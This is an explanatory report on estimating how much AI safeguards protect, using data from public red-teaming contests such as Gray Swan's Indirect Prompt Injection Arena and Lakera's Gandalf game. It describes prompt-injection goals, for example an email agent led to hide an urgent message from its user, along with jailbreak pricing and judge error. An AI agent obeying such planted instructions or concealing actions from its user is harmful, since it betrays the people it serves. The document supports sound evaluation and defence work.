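# Estimating how much a safeguard protects from crowdsourced attack data

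## How public attack contests work and what they record

In a public attack contest, or red-teaming competition, volunteers, usually competing for prize money, try to make AI systems do things the systems are supposed to refuse. AI companies and government institutes sponsor these contests and use the results to find weaknesses and compare systems. The contests are appealing partly because human contestants adapt. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and fit them to a particular target. Motivated contestants come closer to this behavior than a fixed list of test attacks does.

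Contest results also bear on how well a particular safeguard works. A safeguard is any measure added to an AI system to stop misuse or hijacking, such as a classifier that screens messages, extra training, or a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation). If contestants break a system less often with the safeguard than without it, the difference seems to measure how much the safeguard protects. How reliable this measure is depends on who the contestants were, what they chose to attack and what the organisers counted.

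### Goals, volunteers and prizes

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs a series of contests on a website called the Arena. In the first, held in September and October 2024, 631 participants attacked 25 models for $40,000 in prizes, by Gray Swan's count. In December 2026 the company's public record of its tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, listed 19 contests, 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prize money. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that one contest in October 2026 offered $300,000.

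One contest in the series, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, is a good model case because its organisers published so much about it. It ran for three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and results. The targets were AI agents, meaning models that act through tools such as an email account, a code repository or a web browser. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read while working for somebody else, and hopes the agent follows them.

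The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, each with a goal, which is the forbidden outcome that attackers have to produce. In one scenario a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker's goal is to have the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Nearly all the goals required the agent both to do the harmful thing and to give the user no sign of it. Attackers could see the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn.

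Adults from most countries can enter the Arena. Gray Swan allows one account per person, requires participants to write their attacks by hand, and forbids them to share working attacks until it has awarded the prizes. Participants don't need a technical background. According to Kahn, the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had 464 participants, but the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity.

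Prize rules differ between contests and affect what contestants do. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, held in spring 2025, offered $171,800 in prizes. Half went to leaderboards that ranked contestants by their number of breaks, meaning attempts that the contest's judge counted as successful. All contestants shared another $45,000 in proportion to their breaks, and the first person to achieve all of a week's goals on a given model received a $300 bounty. A second break of the same goal on the same model did not count toward the leaderboards, so contestants had good reason to move on after succeeding once. The log of such a contest will therefore contain fewer repeat successes than the same people could have produced.

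### The judge, the log and the success rate

A participant in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena picked a goal and one of 13 models, wrote an attack, and read the agent's response. Dziemian and colleagues call this a chat. If the response looked like a success, the participant could submit the attack, and it was judged only then. One judge was a program that checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, for instance by comparing its tool calls with the target call. The other was a language model that scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 against written criteria such as concealment. To pass, an attack had to score above 7 on every criterion. Most scenarios used both judges. The organisers chose the threshold of 7 from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this one, so a somewhat different threshold would have given a somewhat different number of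 breaks.

Participants did not know which model they were attacking. The site gave each model a false name, different for each participant, and the default model was effectively random. Participants could switch models whenever they liked.

The organisers excluded four goals from a pilot round and counted identical attacks on the same model and goal only once. This left 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 breaks. Dziemian and colleagues calculate a model's attack success rate, the figure most readers will see, by dividing its breaks by its chats. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, over about 12,000 chats, to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, over about 19,600. Newer models have since replaced both, but the spread in the Arena is still wide. In the November 2026 contest, the rates on Gray Swan's tracker range from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models.

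For all models together, the calculation is

8,648 breaks ÷ 271,588 chats = 3.2%.

With submissions below the line it becomes

8,648 breaks ÷ 67,634 submissions = 12.8%.

The second figure is four times the first, for the same models and attackers, because participants submitted only about one chat in four. They chose which chats to submit, and nobody judged the rest. Dividing by chats counts every unsubmitted chat as a failed attack. This must usually be right, since a person who has just read a refusal has no reason to submit it, but it will sometimes be wrong, when a participant misreads a response or has nothing more to gain from that goal. Dividing by submissions avoids that error, but the result then depends heavily on how selective participants were.

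Measuring success per submission instead of per chat can reverse a comparison between a system with a safeguard and the same system without it. In an invented example, participants hold 1,000 chats with each version. Without the safeguard, they get many ambiguous responses and make 400 submissions, of which 100 count as breaks. With it, they get mostly flat refusals and make 40 submissions, of which 20 count as breaks. The safeguard lowers the success rate per chat from 10% to 2%, but the rate per submission rises from 25% to 50%, so by that measure the safeguard appears to have made things worse.

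Published rates do not all use the same denominator. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 breaks in the 2025 contest, which works out to 3.4%, but their average success rate is 12.7% because they divide by user sessions. For another Arena contest, Gray Swan reports that around 7% of submissions succeeded, under a stricter standard that required an attack to work in several test cases. Comparing these percentages therefore doesn't show whether agents became safer or less safe. Below, an attempt is one try by one attacker at one goal against one version of a system, and the attack success rate is breaks divided by attempts unless the text gives another denominator.

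This kind of log links each attempt to a person, a model and a goal, and preserves the order of events. It does not record people who looked at a target but didn't attack it, or the time people spent thinking between attempts.

### Open lanes, guarded lanes and pairs

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena compared different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 differ in developer, training data, size and much else, so the gap between 8.5% and 0.5% is not the effect of any one safeguard. To isolate a safeguard, organisers would have to offer two versions of the same system. Each version that participants can attack is a lane. The open lane has the safeguard under test switched off, and the guarded lane has it switched on. The two are paired lanes if they also share their goals, rules and judge, so that an analyst can match results by attacker or by goal.

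Contests rarely test the same model both with and without a safeguard. Some vendors put filters around their models by default, but the organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena asked them to turn these off, so the contest had no filtered models to compare with the unfiltered ones. It did include Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was trained with the SecAlign method to resist prompt injection, but not the same model without that training. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, focused more directly on safeguards. MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes it as a platform for attacking specific defenses. But attacks on specific defenses don't by themselves show how the same attackers would have done against the undefended system.

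Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model on the public Arena has guardrails. The company sometimes uses models without guardrails in private arenas, where participants are vetted and sign nondisclosure agreements. An analyst who compared a guarded model from a public contest with an unguarded one from a private contest would therefore also be comparing different groups of participants.

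Dziemian and colleagues came closest to an on/off comparison when they tested the "thinking" setting of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, though this setting is not strictly a safeguard. With thinking on, the model can reason at length before it answers; with it off, it replies directly. After the contest, the organisers resubmitted 2,449 successful attacks, unchanged, to both versions. About 30% worked with thinking on and 35% with it off, which suggests that thinking helped a little. But the comparison was probably unfair to the thinking version, which had been a target in the contest, because the organisers had drawn about 200 of the attacks from those that had broken it. The direct version had not taken part, so they had chosen none of the attacks for breaking it. The test also reused old attacks, so it doesn't show what new ones people would have invented against each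 version. The organisers plan to run models in both settings in their next contest.

### Two results for every attacker

For an attacker with a given goal and a fixed budget of attempts, the safeguard's effect is the difference between the result they would get in the open lane and the result they would get in the guarded lane. Statisticians call these two results the attacker's potential outcomes. Both are well defined even if the attacker only ever enters one lane.

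A result counts as 1 if it includes at least one break within the budget and 0 if it includes none. The safeguard's effect on an attacker is their result in the open lane minus their result in the guarded lane. The effect is 1 for an attacker who would break the open lane but not the guarded one, which means the safeguard stopped that person. It is 0 for someone who would break both lanes or neither, and −1 for someone who would break only the guarded lane.

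An ordinary contest records only half of the comparison between a participant's guarded and unguarded results. If someone attacks only the guarded lane, the unguarded result has to come from another participant, who may be a different kind of attacker if people choose their own lanes. Having everyone attack both lanes supplies the missing result, provided that work in one lane does not change the person's result in the other.

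The following contest is invented, and later sections return to it. Each of 400 attackers tries the same single goal in two paired lanes, with the same limit on attempts in each lane.

| | Broke the guarded lane | Did not break the guarded lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broke the open lane** | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| **Did not break the open lane** | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| **Total** | 80 | 320 | 400 |

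Real data would very likely include some people who, like the 20 here, broke only the guarded lane. Language models' responses are partly random, so the same attack can work once and then fail. When Dziemian and colleagues resubmitted successful attacks to the same models, many did not succeed again. Some of the 20 may have been lucky in the guarded lane and unlucky in the other, or the safeguard may have introduced a weakness of its own. One result per lane is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Luck must also account for some of the 120.

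We can fill in the four inner cells of the table above only because the same people attacked both lanes. If the organisers had sent 400 attackers to the open lane and another 400, equally skilled, to the guarded lane, they would have learned only how many people broke each lane, probably about 180 and 80. Those totals fit the table, but they fit equally well a contest in which 80 people could break both lanes, 100 only the open lane, nobody only the guarded lane, and 220 neither.

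Suppose the company behind the system asks how much the safeguard did. The same table supports several correct answers. The company's safety team could report the 120 attackers who got through only when the safeguard was off, either as a share of all 400 participants or as a share of the 180 who broke the open lane. A critic could reply that 80 people broke the guarded lane anyway.

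## What "protective effect" can mean

The safety team and the critic agree on the data but disagree about the estimand, which is the exact quantity a study tries to estimate. A safeguard's protective effect is the difference it makes to a stated outcome for a stated group of attackers. Contests offer several outcomes to choose from, so one safeguard has several protective effects and can look strong by one and useless by another.

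The simplest outcome is whether a person ever gets through. In the invented contest, 180 of 400 attackers (45%) broke the open lane and 80 (20%) broke the guarded lane. The safeguard therefore lowered the share of successful attackers by 25 percentage points, or by 56% of its starting value (25 ÷ 45). A company that expects a thousand such attackers can use the first figure to predict about 250 fewer successes. Vaccine studies usually report the second figure. With a different group, such as beginners, success might fall from 9% to 4%, which is still a 56% cut but only 5 points. Neither figure is sure to hold for a new group. Models that separate skill from difficulty often use a third figure, the odds ratio.

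### Five outcomes

To compute the other effects, we need a few more invented details. Suppose each attacker could make up to ten attempts per lane and stopped at their first break. In the open lane, the 180 successful attackers needed four attempts on average and the other 220 used all ten, making 2,920 attempts in total. In the guarded lane, the 80 successful attackers needed five on average and the other 320 used all ten, making 3,600. An attack family is a set of attacks that count as one because they share a working idea. Suppose the breaks in the open lane belong to 12 families and those in the guarded lane to 9.

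| Outcome | Formula for the effect | Open lane | Guarded lane | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, p | 1 − p(guarded) ÷ p(open) | 6.2% | 2.2% | 64% lower |
| Share of attackers who ever succeed, a | 1 − a(guarded) ÷ a(open) | 45% | 20% | 56% lower |
| Attempts spent per break, t | t(guarded) ÷ t(open) | 16 | 45 | 2.8 times as many |
| Share of goals ever broken, g | 1 − g(guarded) ÷ g(open) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | no change |
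| Attack families that work, f | 1 − f(guarded) ÷ f(open) | 12 | 9 | 25% lower |

Success per attempt weights every attempt equally, so it mostly describes the people who make many attempts. In the open lane, the 220 attackers who never succeeded made three quarters of the attempts. The share of attackers who ever succeed counts each person equally. The choice between these measures matters a lot in real contests, where a small minority of participants can account for most of the activity.

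*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a password-extraction game that the security company Lakera runs. Its attacker failure rate is the share of attackers who never produce a working attack, or 1 − a, which would be 55% in the open lane of the invented contest and 80% in the guarded lane. If each attacker makes only one attempt, the attacker failure rate equals one minus the attack success rate.

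Pfister and colleagues also propose measuring attacks per exploit, the number of attacks a successful attacker needs. Any such measure needs a way to handle people who never succeed. In the invented contest, successful attackers needed an average of four attempts in the open lane and five in the guarded lane. That average leaves out the 320 people who failed against the safeguard. Judged by it alone, the safeguard did very little. Time-to-break analysis, which belongs with the question of when attackers stop, includes them.

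The safeguard had no effect on the share of goals ever broken, because the contest had one goal and somebody achieved it in both lanes. A single goal is an extreme case, but large contests come close to the same result when hundreds of people attack every goal. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could jailbreak every frontier model it tested, meaning that it got the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. But for some models, the time this took rose about fortyfold over six months, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Checking only whether a model can be broken would miss this improvement.

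### Putting a price on a break

The effort that a first break takes can be measured in attempts, hours or money. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, uses dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes its tests of the models that were four developers' flagships in the summer of 2026. The researchers collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from public sources, and had software combine them at random into 1,000 attacks. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. They calculated the headline price by dividing what they had spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they had found. They found 63 for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

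This average spreads the bill over many successes, whereas a real attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculate what an attacker should expect to pay for the first. Their imagined attacker goes through the candidate attacks in random order, tries each on eight requests, drops it unless it works on at least half of them, and tests the survivors on about a hundred. The expected cost is then

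price of one attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one succeeds × correction for near-duplicates.

The two calculations can give very different prices. For Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a price of $24, which appears to be the simple average. The expected cost of a first success, calculated from the same tests, is $206.

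The price also depends on how the attacker works. If the attacker skips the eight-request screen and tests every candidate in full, the median cost across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini still costs more, but the ratio between the two costs grows from 2.4 to 3.6. If the two models were the open and guarded lanes of one system, that ratio would be the protective effect, and it would have grown by half with no change to the safeguard. The attacker's skill matters even more. Of the 500 combinations an experienced attacker put together by hand, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones.

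FAR.AI reports a minimum price of $14,200 for a model that nobody managed to break, assuming that a universal jailbreak exists. The figure is the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, so it seems to reflect the size of the search more than the strength of any particular safeguard. All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The announcement acknowledges that they measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices.

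The correction for near-duplicates can also count attack families without drawing sharp lines between them. Timm and colleagues score each pair of working attacks by the share of their combined components that appears in both, then compute an effective number of distinct attacks. Ten equally good attacks count as ten if they have no components in common, as 1.8 if every pair has half of its components in common, and as one if they are all identical. FAR.AI could do this because its software had assembled the attacks from a list of components. Contestants write theirs freehand, so someone has to decide which attacks share an idea before anyone can count families.

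### What a success rate estimates

A safeguard can have many effects, so the open and guarded figures must at least measure the same one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons do not meet this requirement. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which has no definite value until somebody specifies a threat model. A threat model consists of a criterion for success, a distribution from which the tested goals are sampled, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attackers' knowledge and resources. The analyst also needs a rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single result.

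Two rates support a conclusion about relative safety if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and the rates are valid measurements of those probabilities. In their medical analogy, nobody would declare a new treatment superior because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one, however large the trial.

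They find much the same mistake in an earlier comparison of two attack methods, whose reported success rates were 89% and 31%. The method with the lower rate got one response per goal. The other got 392 and counted as successful if the best of them succeeded. Analysts call these one-shot and best-of-K success, where K is the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

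1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 1% and K = 392 this comes to 98%. Even an attack that rarely works will almost always succeed at least once if it is tried enough times, so a researcher can raise a success rate simply by allowing more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, an older model, 160 requests without any attack method, repeating each one 50 times, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

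Paired lanes use the same goals, rules and judge by design, which removes much of the coherence problem. The number of attempts can still differ, because attackers decide how long to keep going. Suppose a safeguard halves the success rate per attempt from 2% to 1%, and attackers respond by making 20 attempts in the guarded lane instead of the 10 they make in the open one. The chance that an attacker succeeds at least once is then 18.3% in the open lane and 18.2% in the guarded lane. An analyst who compared only the shares of successful attackers would conclude that the safeguard does nothing. Setting a fixed attempt budget in both lanes, or comparing them at the same number of attempts, avoids this error. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is doubtful for people who learn as they go.

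Goals differ in difficulty too, so the average chance per attempt is not enough to predict best-of-K success. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings that control how random a model's output is. In most settings the one-shot success rate stayed near 20%, but the best-of-49 rate rose with the randomness. Many goals had gone from practically no chance of success per attempt to a small one, which barely changed the average but made at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely.

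Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn this observation into a forecast in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the chance of success per attempt varies from goal to goal according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the share of goals on which every attempt has failed is then roughly proportional to N^(−α). A smaller α means that more goals have a chance of success close to zero, so this share falls more slowly as N grows.

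They tested the forecast on 159 harmful requests with several automated attack methods. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would be broken within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumed that each request's observed success rate was its true rate, was off by 12 points, largely because it treated any request without a success so far as unbreakable. They also found that rankings can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did better than another on the first attempt but fell behind by the fifteenth. By the thousandth, it had broken 75% of the requests, while the other had broken 93%. The ranking of safeguards could change in the same way, so a comparison of safeguards needs to specify the number of attempts allowed.

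### Leaky and all-or-nothing protection

Vaccine researchers have studied a closely related problem for decades. A vaccine that halves infections might halve everyone's risk at each exposure, or it might protect half the recipients completely and the rest not at all. *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate* (Edlefsen, 2014) calls the first kind leaky and the second all-or-none, now usually called all-or-nothing. If everyone is exposed once, the two vaccines prevent the same share of infections. If people are exposed repeatedly, the leaky vaccine prevents a smaller share, because each exposure is another chance for it to fail.

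Edlefsen distinguishes per-exposure efficacy, the reduction in risk at a single exposure, from attack-rate efficacy, the reduction in the share of people who ever become infected. For a safeguard, an exposure corresponds to an attack attempt and an infection to a break.

In this invented example, every attempt in the open lane has a 1% chance of success at any goal, and two safeguards each cut the average chance by 90%. The leaky safeguard lowers the chance to 0.1% for every goal. The all-or-nothing safeguard makes 90% of the goals impossible and leaves the rest at 1%. The table gives the share of goals broken at least once.

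| Attempts at each goal | Open lane | Leaky safeguard | All-or-nothing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 10.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 10.0% |

After ten attempts, the two safeguards are practically indistinguishable. After a thousand, the leaky one has failed on about 63% of the goals (1 − 0.999^1,000) and the all-or-nothing one on about 10%, yet both still fit the description "90% fewer successes per attempt". If a company's attackers give up after a few tries, either safeguard would serve it about equally well. If they can automate their attempts, the leaky safeguard mainly delays them, though that may be enough if the company can detect and ban them in the meantime.

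Leaky protection is also weakest against the most persistent people. Edlefsen gives the example of a leaky vaccine that halves the risk at each exposure. It protects about half of the people who have one exposure, but someone with nine exposures has only a 0.5^9, or 0.2%, chance of being protected every time. In a contest, a few enthusiasts who make thousands of attempts can therefore beat a leaky safeguard that stops nearly everyone else.

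Real safeguards probably fall between the extremes, as real vaccines do. *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* describes intermediate cases, including vaccines that partially protect some people and don't protect others, and vaccines whose effect varies from person to person according to a beta distribution. For a safeguard, we also have to ask whether it completely closes certain goals, as in the table, or certain attack families. If it closes attack families, a goal that looks closed will open again as soon as somebody thinks of an attack from another family.

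The overall success rate doesn't show which kind of protection a safeguard gives. With 1,000 attempts at each of 100 goals, both safeguards in the table would allow about 100 breaks in 100,000 attempts, but the breaks would be distributed differently. With the leaky safeguard, they would fall by chance, leaving about 37 goals with no break, 37 with one and 26 with two or more. With the all-or-nothing safeguard, about 90 goals would have no breaks and the other ten would have about ten each.

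To see this pattern, an analyst needs many attempts at the same goals, a count of those attempts, and results from people who continue after their first success. Prize rules that reward only a person's first break of each goal discourage this. Different attackers can still supply repeat successes at a goal if the organisers keep offering it after somebody has broken it.

Data from the open lane is also needed, since breaks may cluster on a few goals only because those goals are easy, with or without a safeguard. All-or-nothing protection shows up in goals that attackers break regularly in the open lane and never in the guarded one. It takes many attempts to establish that a goal is never broken. A goal with a 0.1% chance of being broken per attempt has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a less than 1% chance of surviving 5,000.

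Vaccine researchers usually can't observe exposures. Edlefsen concludes that without exposure data, the times and types of infections are not enough to show whether a vaccine's per-exposure effect varies between people or between strains of the disease. Contest organisers are better placed because their logs list every attempt. But attempts vary much more in quality than the word "exposure" suggests, and a thousand careless ones provide little evidence of how a goal would stand up to a careful one.

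The distinction also limits how reliable forecasts based on few attempts can be. A beta distribution gives every goal a nonzero chance of success, so the method of Feng and colleagues always predicts that enough attempts will achieve every goal. If a safeguard has made 90% of the goals impossible, that prediction is wrong, and the first hundred attempts may not reveal the error.

### When the judge makes mistakes

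So far the calculations have assumed that every recorded break is real and that the judge missed none. Two numbers describe how far an actual judge departs from this. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it accepts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the success rate that a study should expect to observe:

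expected rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

In their example, attacks on two systems truly succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected measured success rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of the successes on the first system and wrongly accepts 16% of the failures, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. If the first were a guarded lane and the second an open lane, a worthless safeguard would appear to have cut successes by almost a quarter. This happens because the balance between the two kinds of error differs between the systems, even though the judge's overall accuracy is the same.

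Judge error can distort the measured protective effect even when the error rates are the same in both lanes. FAR.AI checked its judge, a combination of three automated evaluators, against human labels for 600 responses. Timm and colleagues report that the judge wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Suppose a judge with these error rates scores a contest in which a safeguard cuts the true success rate per attempt from 10% to 1%. The expected measured rates are 9.7% and 3.0%, so a 90% reduction looks like a 69% reduction. Most of the recorded breaks in the guarded lane would be false positives because real ones are so rare there.

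Best-of-K measures make false positives much worse. If errors were independent, a judge that accepts 2.3% of failed attacks would credit 90% of attackers with at least one break after 100 failures each. The actual figure should be lower, because judges tend to misread the same kind of response repeatedly, so their errors cluster. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents the problem using 6,642 human-labelled responses. In one comparison, an attack method that relies on very many tries had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false positives.

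A safeguard can change the judge's error rates because it changes the responses being judged. A fixed refusal is easy to classify, so if a filter substitutes one for suspicious responses, false positives in the guarded lane may almost disappear. The safeguard then gets credit for removing breaks that never happened. Extra training or a stricter system prompt may instead produce hedged, partial or evasive answers, which are harder to classify than either a refusal or full compliance. Pfister and colleagues found that protective system prompts shortened a model's answers to ordinary, harmless requests and changed their content, even when the model did not refuse. Length alone may affect the judge's accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that measured success rates fall as responses get longer, which they think judge error could explain. They also mention that two judges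 often misclassified one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1, an older model, as harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers more direct evidence that judges do better on some models than on others. On requests with no special attack, one widely used judge was right about 45% of the responses from one model and 58% of those from another, in a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses. These cases were difficult because people had labelled only responses that a different judge had already flagged as harmful, so accuracy over a whole contest log should be higher. The experiments also did not include safeguards, but the paper warns that some could make judges less accurate, such as a training method that makes a model produce incoherent text when it receives an unsafe request.

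Some goals avoid most of this trouble. If the goal is a particular tool call, a program can check whether the agent made it, however the agent phrased its reply. In Lakera's game the player has to enter the correct password. For goals that consist of harmful text, the analyst can measure the judge's errors separately in each lane and correct each rate:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

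This gives 50% for both of the systems that scored 46% and 60%. It works only if the analyst knows the judge's error rates in each lane, and the TPR is hardest to estimate in the guarded lane. People can remove the false positives by reviewing every break the judge accepted. But the breaks it missed are scattered among thousands of apparent failures, and there are few of them when the safeguard is good.

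Timm and colleagues argue that judge error does not affect their ranking because the error rates were similar across models. For successful attacks that the judge missed, the evidence of similarity comes from the two models they could break, where the judge missed 23% and 25%. Reviewers also labelled 200 responses from two better-protected models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but found no successful attacks, so the team could not estimate how often the judge would miss one.

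## Who takes part and which lane they attack

Even with a perfect judge, people may break the guarded lane less often because the better attackers went elsewhere. Who attacks each lane depends on who chooses to enter the contest, which lanes the organisers let them attack, and where entrants with access to both lanes choose to spend their time.

### Who volunteers

If every volunteer attacks both lanes, the comparison is fair for those volunteers, but it may not hold for anyone else. A contest that attracts skilled people will overstate how often an average attacker breaks either lane. It could also make the same safeguard look stronger or weaker, because the difference between the lanes should be largest for people of intermediate skill. If beginners succeed in the open lane only 5% of the time, no safeguard can lower their success by more than 5 percentage points. The difference is also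 small for experts who break both lanes nearly every time.

The comparison becomes unfair if the two lanes run at different times and draw different volunteers. Gray Swan's Fredrikson told Kahn that attacking today's agents takes much more technical expertise than fooling the chatbots of 2024, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. A guarded lane from 2026 and an open lane from 2024 would therefore have different attackers. If the later group is more skilled, the safeguard will look weaker than it is. But Gray Swan has also added challenges for beginners, which could lower the average skill, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

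### Who may enter each lane

Entry rules are a more serious problem, because unguarded systems are often open only to vetted people, as in Gray Swan's private arenas. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes a similar programme, in which vetted cybersecurity professionals can test Anthropic's strongest models with fewer safeguards. Companies have good reason to restrict access, since they can't give an unguarded version of a dangerous system to everyone who asks. As a result, more dangerous systems are less likely to have a public open lane.

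Vetted testers are probably better attackers than the average member of the public, so putting them in the open lane and the public in the guarded one exaggerates the safeguard's protective effect. Suppose that 40% of vetted testers and 15% of public entrants can break the system, and that the safeguard does nothing. It would still appear to cut the success rate by more than 60%.

The bias can also run the other way. If the outcome is whether anyone ever achieves a goal, several hundred members of the public have many more chances than a dozen invited experts, so the guarded lane may look worse than the open one. The simplest remedy is to have the vetted group attack both lanes. That gives a fair comparison of the lanes for vetted people, and comparing their results in the guarded lane with the public's shows how far the two groups differ.

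### Which lane an entrant chooses

When people can attack either lane, the direction of the bias depends on what attracts them to each one. Prizes for the total number of breaks draw ambitious contestants to the open lane, where breaks are easier, which makes the safeguard look better than it is. A bounty for breaking the guarded lane draws those contestants there instead and makes the safeguard look worse than it is. Curiosity, reputation and boredom also affect which lane people choose, and an analyst can't tell the direction of the bias without other evidence of how good each lane's attackers are.

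The organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena tried to limit this kind of selection by giving the models false names. Dziemian and colleagues report that most of the 13 models drew between 130 and 160 different attackers, and that models with more attackers did not have clearly higher or lower success rates. They conclude that the differences in robustness come from the models and not from uneven attention. The similar counts are reassuring, but some models may still have drawn more skilled attackers than others. The contest had 464 participants, so these figures imply that the average person attacked only about four models. The false names also concealed less as the contest went on, because participants could tell from a model's first few replies whether their attacks were starting to work, and then stay or switch.

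### The Gandalf trial

Organisers can assign people to lanes at random instead of letting them choose. The closest published experiment is a version of Lakera's password game, Gandalf, that ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024. Pfister and colleagues collected 279,675 prompts from about 15,400 players. Each player faced up to six levels and had to get a language model to reveal a password, then enter it to reach the next level.

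| Level | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | A short instruction describing the forbidden behavior |
| C1 | Level B plus a filter that looks for certain words |
| C2 | Level B plus a second call to the model, which checks the exchange |
| C3 | A longer and more detailed instruction |
| D | The filter, the checker and the long instruction together |

Every player started with A, then played B, the three C levels in an order randomized for each player, and finally D. Each player was also randomly assigned one of three OpenAI models and one of three setups: a general chatbot, a tool that summarises text, or a chatbot restricted to certain topics.

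At first, Lakera assigned 60% of players to GPT-3.5, 30% to GPT-4o-mini and 10% to GPT-4. On 23 October, after checking which combinations were short of data, the team changed these shares to 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. It also began to send fewer players to the general chatbot and more to the other two setups. The order of the C levels stayed uniformly random, so these changes do not affect comparisons between those safeguards within one model and setup.

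Comparisons between models need more care, because a larger share of GPT-4's players came from the later weeks, after the game had changed. Until 21 October, a bug put a wrong password next to the right one in level C3 of the general setup. Pfister and colleagues believe the bug made no significant difference, though they did not investigate it. An analyst can avoid the problem by comparing players within each period, or by weighting them according to the odds that applied when they arrived.

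Lakera showed the trial to 1% of visitors, then to 10%, then to all of them, and always let them return to the classic game. Even when every visitor saw the trial first, only about 30% of all prompts went to its levels. Most of the trial data therefore came from people who liked the new version enough to stay.

### Later levels contain only survivors

In the general setup, 89% of players solved level A and 62% solved level B, but in the summarisation setup only 26% solved level B. Everyone who reached the C levels had already beaten B, so the attackers there were better than those at B, and they were a more select group in the summarisation setup than in the general one.

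Pfister and colleagues warn that this selection probably depends on the model too. In the general setup, level B stopped 38% of the players who got GPT-4o-mini but about 20% of those who got either of the other models. In a hypothetical example, two models each get 50 experts and 50 beginners. On the first model, all the experts and 40 of the beginners pass level B; on the second, only the experts do. At the next level, 60% of experts and 10% of beginners succeed, whichever model they have, so the success rate is 38% on the first model (34 of 90) and 60% on the second (30 of 50). The second model looks much weaker there only because its level B had already stopped the beginners.

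In the trial's general setup with GPT-4, level C3 stopped 93% of the players who faced it. Level D uses the same long instruction and adds two more safeguards, yet players' listed failure rate there is only 78%. Extra safeguards may occasionally interfere with each other, but a likelier explanation is that only people who had already beaten all three C levels reached D. The size of the gap is doubtful, however, because elsewhere in the paper the share of players who beat D in the general setup is given as 2.9%, which does not fit a 78% failure rate unless GPT-4's results were very unusual.

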